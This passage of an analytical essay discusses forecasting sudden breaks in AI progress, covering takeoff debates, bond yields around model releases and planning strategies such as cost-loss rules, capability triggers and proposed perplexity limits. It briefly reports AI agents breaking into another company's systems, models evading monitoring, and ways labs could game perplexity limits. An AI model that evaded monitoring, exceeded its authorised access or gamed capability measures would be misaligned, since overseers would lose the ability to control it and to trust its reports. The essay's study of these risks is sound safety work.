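In none of these cases could anyone reliably predict when a break would come. Technologies approaching a known threshold, such as the range planes needed to cross the Atlantic, came closest to an exception. In finance, a steep rise in prices or debt often signaled unusual danger. Nobody has found a comparable signal for breaks in AI trends.

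### Why the base rates can't be compared

The rates in the table have different units. The 53% is a share of run-ups, the 12% is a share of country-years, and the 0.1% is a rate per technology trend per year. The same events can have very different rates depending on the unit. AI Impacts' large jumps occurred in 32% of its trends. Grace calculated that they made up an average of 1.4% of the new records in a trend, which is still more than ten times the rate per year.

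The number of trends people watch also matters. If each trend has a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year, someone following a thousand unrelated trends would see about one a year. Investors follow far fewer industries, and those tend to crash together.

The events differ in severity too. For a share index whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 18%, a 40% fall is about two standard deviations of a two-year change. For a technology whose cost falls 10% a year, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 15%, a sudden gain worth a hundred years of progress is about 67 standard deviations of a one-year change, which is larger than any stock-market crash in history by the same measure.

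### Forecasts that change the outcome

If investors believe a forecast of a crash, they sell immediately, so the price falls before most of them can profit from it. Even a doubtful forecast may have this effect. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Share prices fell at about the same time, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), though the essay may not have been the cause. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, wasn't convinced by the essay's scenario, because somebody must receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

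When people believe a forecast about technology, it attracts investment, which can make the predicted event happen sooner. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes an interview in which Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, says he expects companies to build too much computing capacity because "everybody's going to race". Halperin said Meta had recently borrowed about $27 billion in a single bond issue, which he understood to be the largest of its kind ever.

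Disbelief can delay a technology in the same way. After the first Atlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to get a second one working, and Grace attributes most of that delay to a lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts, put in his own money and kept founding new companies. His persistence may have made the cable arrive years earlier, but it hardly affected the size of the jump.

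This explains why a public forecast quickly loses its value in the share market but can keep it in engineering. It doesn't explain why economists miss recessions, since their forecasts can't change output overnight. Money helps only when people know what to build. In 1936, a huge budget for Szilard's chain reaction would have gone into testing the wrong elements, unless somebody happened to notice fission. People who believe a forecast may also try to prevent the event, which is why the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

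### Crowded fields and easy gains

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute over whether AI will improve gradually back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many inventions to add up over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano took up the question in an online chat, and they continued it with Cotra the following week.

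Christiano argues that competition makes technological progress more gradual. When few people work on a problem, one good idea or one large budget can put somebody far ahead. Once many well-funded teams are competing, they have already made the easy improvements, and each new improvement adds a little. Investors also have a reason to pay for weaker versions first. If a certain sum could train an AI able to take over the world, half that sum would probably have trained a less capable but still very valuable one six months earlier, and somebody would have wanted the profits. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

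Christiano accepted that jumps happen in neglected fields, and his main example is the board game Go. Individuals or small groups wrote most Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of trend. After adjusting for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano estimated the lead at about ten years, which would only just count as a jump under AI Impacts' rules.

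Yudkowsky replied that small changes in a technology can have enormous effects. His clearest example is the nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average.

| Neutrons produced by each neutron | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 45 |
| 1.001 | about 22 billion |

The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. This was the slightly worse version that Christiano's argument requires, but it came too late and did too little to warn anyone. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may have a similar threshold. He argues that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

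Yudkowsky also used financial markets to argue against Christiano. Markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, though he had read about those troubles weeks earlier. He asked why investment should make AI's effects arrive early and smoothly if markets with so many participants can react late and wildly. Christiano pointed out that the market was down only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting 2.5% lower over the two weeks before that. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings.

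The comparison with markets is weaker than it looks, because competition has opposite effects in the two fields. Competition among traders removes the predictable part of price changes and leaves mostly surprises, while competition among technology developers removes the easy gains and leaves mostly small steps. A company's share price can therefore move erratically while its products improve smoothly.

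The technology histories give Christiano some support, because secondary features of products, such as a ship's size, jumped far more often than other measures. But AI Impacts didn't measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the open questions.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano, because the largest jump in the data came from one of the most expensive projects of its time. He replied that the bomb was more sudden than almost any other technology. The country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the bomb still needed several more years and more money before it clearly gave more destruction per dollar than ordinary explosives. This fits AI Impacts' finding that the first bombs weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives. However, a general in 1945 would have cared more that a single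 plane could destroy a city.

Atlantic crossings suggest a different weakness in the theory. Passenger liners competed for speed for about eighty years and improved gradually, as Christiano would expect. Then planes crossed at about four times their speed. Competition among shipping companies had used up the easy gains for ships, but that was no evidence of how fast planes would be. Christiano expects most newcomers to enter a contest while they are still slightly worse than the leaders, but planes couldn't enter until they had the range. Smooth progress in today's AI methods is similarly weak evidence about a method that nobody is using yet.

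AI progress since 2021 has so far been closer to what Christiano expected. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling every year. Improvement was gradual in that sense, but he underestimated its speed, since the combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew 4.8-fold in 2025 alone. He also expected AI to make the whole field move twice as fast at some point, with the next doubling perhaps six months later. METR's estimate would put one company, Anthropic, near the first doubling.

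But Yudkowsky's strongest claims are about what happens after a threshold, so smooth progress before that threshold can't refute them. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Strong trends and weak ones

A trend helps forecasters when it is large compared with the noise around it. In the random-walk model, yearly shocks with standard deviation σ partly cancel out, so a drift of μ a year outweighs them after about (σ/μ)² years, or somewhat longer because forecasters have to estimate the drift.

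| Series | Drift a year | Shocks | Years until the trend outweighs the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor prices | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Solar module prices | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Share index (illustrative) | +0.06 | 0.18 | 9 |
| Aluminium prices | −0.02 | 0.08 | 16 |

The size of the trend relative to the noise best explains why forecasting that "the trend continues" was hard to beat for technology costs but useless for calling the stock market over a year or two. It probably also explains why forecasts did well in the 2025 survey of AI benchmarks, since Epoch AI's index was rising by far more each year than its typical error. Some technologies, such as aluminium, don't have a strong trend, and Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes strong trends look more common than they are.

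A strong trend doesn't make breaks easier to forecast. The cost of DNA sequencing was falling steeply and fairly steadily just before its break. A strong trend may even make a break more harmful, because more people will have planned on the trend continuing.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Economists and market strategists mostly work for institutions where being wrong along with everyone else is safe. Technology forecasters often have something to sell or warn about, which gives them a reason to predict dramatic change. If these incentives were the main cause of errors, economists and strategists would predict too little change and technology forecasters too much.

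Economists missed most recessions, though most of them forecast one for 2023 that never came. Technologists erred in both directions. Kurzweil and the forecasters of cheap nuclear power were too optimistic, while energy experts underestimated solar power and batteries. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had little to sell, gave AI almost no chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Failing to expect enough change explains these underestimates better than self-interest does.

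Incentives probably affect how people phrase forecasts more than how large their errors are. Someone issuing a warning has little reason to attach a date that could prove it wrong. During the 2021 discussions, Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to state his expectations in advance if he was going to claim later that events had proved him right. Yudkowsky answered that his confident predictions concerned a late stage of AI development. That position is coherent, but it makes his view very hard to test before AI reaches that stage.

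### Share prices and the dot-com crash

Share prices are a poor guide to the progress of technology, even though investors lose money when they are wrong. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015, but the number of internet users worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. Investors in 1999 were right that the internet would change daily life, but wrong about how much profit the companies of the day would make from it, and how soon.

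A company's share price depends on its profits, and competition can keep those low even while a technology spreads quickly. Christiano's views on Nvidia are a small example of how hard it is to predict share prices from a technology's growth. In 2021 he correctly expected spending on AI to grow enormously. But he also expected rivals to erode Nvidia's markup, which he estimated at about tenfold, and had moved most of his Nvidia investment into other chip companies. Those companies' shares had gained 50% over the previous year, while Nvidia's had gained 70%. By 2025 Nvidia was so valuable that analysts worried about the market's dependence on it.

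The fall in chip shares in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. According to Ehsan, the PHLX index closed on 20 November at its lowest level since the June peak. Williams reported that, in the same week, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Halperin thinks AI could bring a boom like that of the late 1990s, with very fast revenue growth but nothing close to a new Industrial Revolution within five years.

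### Interest rates and transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates are a better place to look than shares. "Transformative AI" here means AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, to something like 30% a year. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone. In the simplest version of the theory,

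real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate by 56 percentage points. Shares are harder to interpret because extinction would make them worthless, while faster growth might raise their price.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the three economists first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) developed the theory. On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years but still within the historical range. He concluded that market prices didn't reflect great confidence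 in explosive growth.

The qualification "great confidence" matters because long-term rates barely respond to modest probabilities. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years would be worth almost nothing to its owner after extinction or in a world of extreme abundance, so its price today falls by roughly the probability of those outcomes. Spread over thirty years, a modest fall in price raises the annual rate only slightly.

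| Chance investors give to extinction or explosive growth within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

A rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with near-certainty, but it could reflect a 20% chance or no chance, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI.

Other economists doubt that AI would raise rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar buys something far more desirable in 2040, people may save more for it, which lowers rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a similar result through inequality. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra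 return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. The latest version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared how US government bond yields moved around those dates with how they moved around 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years.

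Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. Over the 15 trading days on either side, a fall this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of tests), but over 30 days chance could explain it (p = 0.132). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for human-level AI earlier. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates.

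In the simple theory, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. An average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It is odd that good news about AI would do either. The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" in its post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which discussed an earlier version of the study with fewer releases. Andrews and Farboodi now lean towards yes, arguing that investors must be taking transformative AI seriously if its progress moves the price of bonds not directly related to AI.

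Yields could also fall because investors expect more growth, and there are two explanations of how. In Maresca's, AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and a co-author argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish between the explanations.

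The size of the effect is also hard to believe. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the first version's estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the total would be 3 points. Yet by March 2026 the 30-year real rate was at its highest in two decades. Either most of the falls faded after a few weeks, or something else pushed rates up even more.

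## How much strategy on AI should rely on forecasts

Neither bond yields nor published forecasts can show when the next break in AI progress will happen, but companies and governments still have to decide how to prepare for one. How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Some choices would be the same whether the chance of a break is 20% or 60%, while others depend heavily on when it happens.

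### When preparing is worth the cost

Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for choices of this kind. Suppose preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L if the event happens. Anyone who prepares pays C every time, while anyone who doesn't loses an extra L with probability p. Preparing is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%.

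| Forecast chance of the event | Average loss avoided | Cost of preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 1 | Don't prepare |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | Prepare |
| 60% | 12 | 1 | Prepare |

The forecasters at 20% and 60% should make the same choice even though they are 40 points apart, so settling their disagreement wouldn't improve this decision. The 17-point gap between 3% and 20% matters more because it changes which choice is best.

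The two forecasters might still need to settle their disagreement for another decision. If a more drastic measure costs 4 and avoids a further loss of 10, it is worth taking when the risk is above 40%, so the forecaster who puts the risk at 60% should take it and the one who puts it at 20% shouldn't. An AI company might find that better security for its models is worth buying once the risk reaches 5%, but that halting training for a year is worth it only once the risk reaches 40%.

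### Waiting for proof

Waiting until a break is certain has an obvious attraction. Someone who prepares now pays 1, while someone who pays only after proof arrives spends 0.2 on average if the chance of a break is 20%. But waiting works only if

detection lag + preparation time < time from the break to the harm

Epoch AI's data took 9 to 16 months to show the 2024 break with any confidence. The other figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that harm follows 24 months after the break.

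| Detection lag | Preparation time | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 21 months | Ready 3 months early |
| 16 months | 12 months | 28 months | 4 months too late |
| 16 months | 4 months, with a plan already drafted | 20 months | Ready 4 months early |

Preparation time is the easiest part to shorten in advance. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Building such tools costs much less than using them, so even people who doubt that a jump is near could support building them.

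Nobody knows how long the harm would take to follow. It could be quick if AI starts to improve its own software without needing more chips. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence is about a year away in that case. Everything listed in the table would then come too late, so people would have to act on a probability, using the cost-loss rule.

Companies can also gain time by slowing down. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Six weeks may be enough to finish a specific security task, but it is short compared with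 a detection lag of nine months or more.

### Planning around the likeliest date

The AI Futures Project's scenarios are the best-known attempt to think about AI month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but the group's November 2026 update bases a recommendation on a date. Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI that can replace the best human researchers is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

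A forecast with a date lets planners check whether precautions will be ready in time. If a security upgrade takes eighteen months and the AI that requires it is expected in twelve, somebody must either find a faster upgrade or delay the AI. People who only know that AI may become dangerous "at some point" can put off this choice indefinitely.

But the forecast date keeps changing. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident", and less than three months later they moved their dates much earlier. The methods in the November update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and someone with a twelve-month project would need to know which end of that range to believe.

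Even the most likely year in a forecast may have a low probability. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance and every other year less, a plan that works only for 2027 has a 75% chance of being wrong. It could also leave an organisation with exhausted staff and no money for 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends a pause, which depends less on predicting the right year because extra time for safety work would also help if the date turned out to be 2029.

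### Spreading effort across short and long timelines

Since nobody can reliably predict when a break will come, an organisation could divide its effort between preparing for an early one and preparing for a late one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that the early case deserves more effort than its probability alone suggests, because people and money that don't exist yet can help only if the break comes late.

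Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and thinks there is a 30% chance of a jump in AI within three years. The funder splits the money between the early future, in which the jump happens by then, and the late future, in which it doesn't. Assume the good done in each future grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so four times the money does twice as much good. If no more money will ever arrive, the best split puts about 16 units into the early future. If another 300 units will arrive in time for the late future, the funder should put about 62 of today's 100 into the early one, even though it is less likely.

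This strategy still depends on a forecast. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance of an early break would justify only 5 units, and a 50% chance would justify all 100. Small sums may also achieve nothing if the work requires a minimum amount of money. For example, half the money needed to protect a data centre against a foreign intelligence service may not protect it at all.

### Acting on measured triggers

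Under a third approach, a company decides in advance what it will do when its AI gains a certain capability, whenever that happens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers' safety frameworks list capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out simulated key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

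People who disagree about when AI will gain a capability can still agree on a rule for responding to it. Someone who expects the capability in 2050 loses little by promising to respond if it appears in 2027. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, says the approach is compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress but relies on accurate evaluations. It also notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

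Evaluations may not be accurate enough to show when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's estimate in October 2026 was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a company waits for the central estimate to reach 2, there is a good chance it has already crossed the threshold. If it acted when the top of the range reached 2, the central estimate would be about 1.4, assuming the same relative error. That would be safer but would produce more false alarms.

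### OpenAI's perplexity limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers agree on common limits that are based on perplexity and other measurements and don't depend on tests of particular skills. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

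Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and L is the pretraining loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to 1/3, its perplexity falls to 3, so lower is better.

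Pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It may also have shown another break. Using figures OpenAI published for 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders learned of this about nine months after it began, so some of the detection lag comes from secrecy, and companies could shorten it by publishing their figures. The evidence for the break isn't conclusive, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artifact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity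 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the idea that labs should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their post doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but no lab can break the rule until the limit has a number.

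### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model gets rewards for solving problems or writing working code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

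| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to train models with lower perplexity than GPT-4, the agreement would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. A limit would matter more now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

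Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train, so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as good. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

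He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published some candidate measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its research that AI does and how well people oversee its AI agents. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to define and harder for outsiders to check, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment showed.

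*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a company could cheat on such a limit. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any token with a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in training.

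Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If somebody then broke or relaxed the limit, AI could very quickly reach the level it would have reached without it. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and other limits could follow. They also think reinforcement learning alone, applied to today's pretrained models, could plausibly produce AI that replaces the best human researchers.

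A perplexity limit also requires some forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Choosing a limit therefore means guessing where the danger starts. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models, which partly avoids this guessing if somebody can measure whether monitoring still works.

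### Building resilience whatever the date

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for reforming institutions and strengthening society's ability to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

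Most resilience measures don't need a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better off whether an attack comes in 2027 or 2040, and it also benefits in an ordinary power cut. In the cost-loss rule, these side benefits reduce C. If a measure costs 1 and brings 0.8 of benefits whether or not an attack happens, its net cost is 0.2 and the threshold falls from 5% to 1%.

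After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Altman made a related argument for slowing down. He said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But resilience takes years to build, and it is much less useful against a harm that nobody can recover from. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, hospitals and power companies will have little time to change, and backup systems won't help much against a superintelligence that people can't control. There is also always another system to strengthen. Planners still need some idea of which harms are likely and how soon, even if they don't need a date.

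### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision making is a way to compare such strategies without first agreeing on probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for long-term planning, and water agencies in the American West have used it to plan for uncertain rainfall and demand. It has four steps:

1. List several plans and a wide range of possible futures.
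2. Calculate how each plan does in each future.
3. Find the futures in which a plan fails badly.
4. Change the plan to cover those failures, and test it again.

One way to compare the results is by regret, which is a plan's loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. The losses in this example are invented.

| Plan | Break within a year | Break in five years | No break for decades | Largest regret |
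|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on the coming year | 30 | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Wait for proof | 100 | 25 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare now, then act on triggers | 45 | 30 | 4 | 15 |

The third plan is never the best, but it is always close to the best. If the two later futures are equally likely, it also has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of a break within a year is between about 8% and 55%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% would therefore choose the same plan, so they could act together without resolving their disagreement.

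The method still relies on judgment. Someone has to choose the futures and estimate the losses, and leaving out a future in which a weak plan does badly can make that plan look robust. The four strategies can also be combined, as in the third plan in the table. It funds some preparation now, as the cost-loss rule recommends when the threshold is low, and delays the most expensive measures until a trigger occurs.

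### Humility, wide ranges and false alarms

Doing nothing yet about AI also depends on a judgment about what is likely, though people often justify it by saying that nobody can predict AI. If a precaution costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, skipping it makes sense only if the chance of the event is below 5%. Someone who claims to have no idea of the chance can't also be confident that it is below 5%.

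The opposite mistake is to use uncertainty to justify anything. If a disaster would cost 100,000 times as much as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.001%, and no forecasting record can distinguish a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%. Someone could use this argument to justify expensive precautions against a hundred different disasters. Planners can partly guard against this by considering whether the precaution would work. If it has only a 1% chance of working, the threshold rises to 0.1%. It also helps if they write down in advance what evidence would make them stop.

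False alarms cost trust as well as money. If each false alarm does extra damage F, for example because people ignore the next warning, the threshold becomes

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

With the same C of 1 and L of 20, an F of 1 raises the threshold from 5% to 9.5%, and an F of 4 raises it to 21%, so the forecaster at 20% should no longer prepare. This is a reason to start with measures that are cheap and useful even if the forecast event never happens, and to state a probability with every warning. People should expect four out of five warnings given at 20% to come to nothing, though they may not remember this afterwards.

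Uncertainty isn't a reason to forecast slow progress either. Suppose three people each think a break in AI is equally likely to come before or after a date about 12 years away, but differ in how sure they are. The table uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for their uncertainty, so a break in a quarter of the expected time is as likely as one that takes four times as long.

| Range with a two-thirds chance of containing the date | Chance of a break within 3 years | Chance of a wait of more than 48 years |
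|---|---|---|
| 7 to 20 years | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 to 33 years | 8% | 8% |
| 3 to 54 years | 18% | 18% |

With a threshold of 5%, only the most confident of the three can ignore the possibility of a break within three years. Someone who distrusts AI forecasts should therefore prepare for an early break more than someone who is sure it will take about 12 years. But distrust raises the estimated chance of a very long wait just as much, so that person should also choose precautions that people can keep up for decades.
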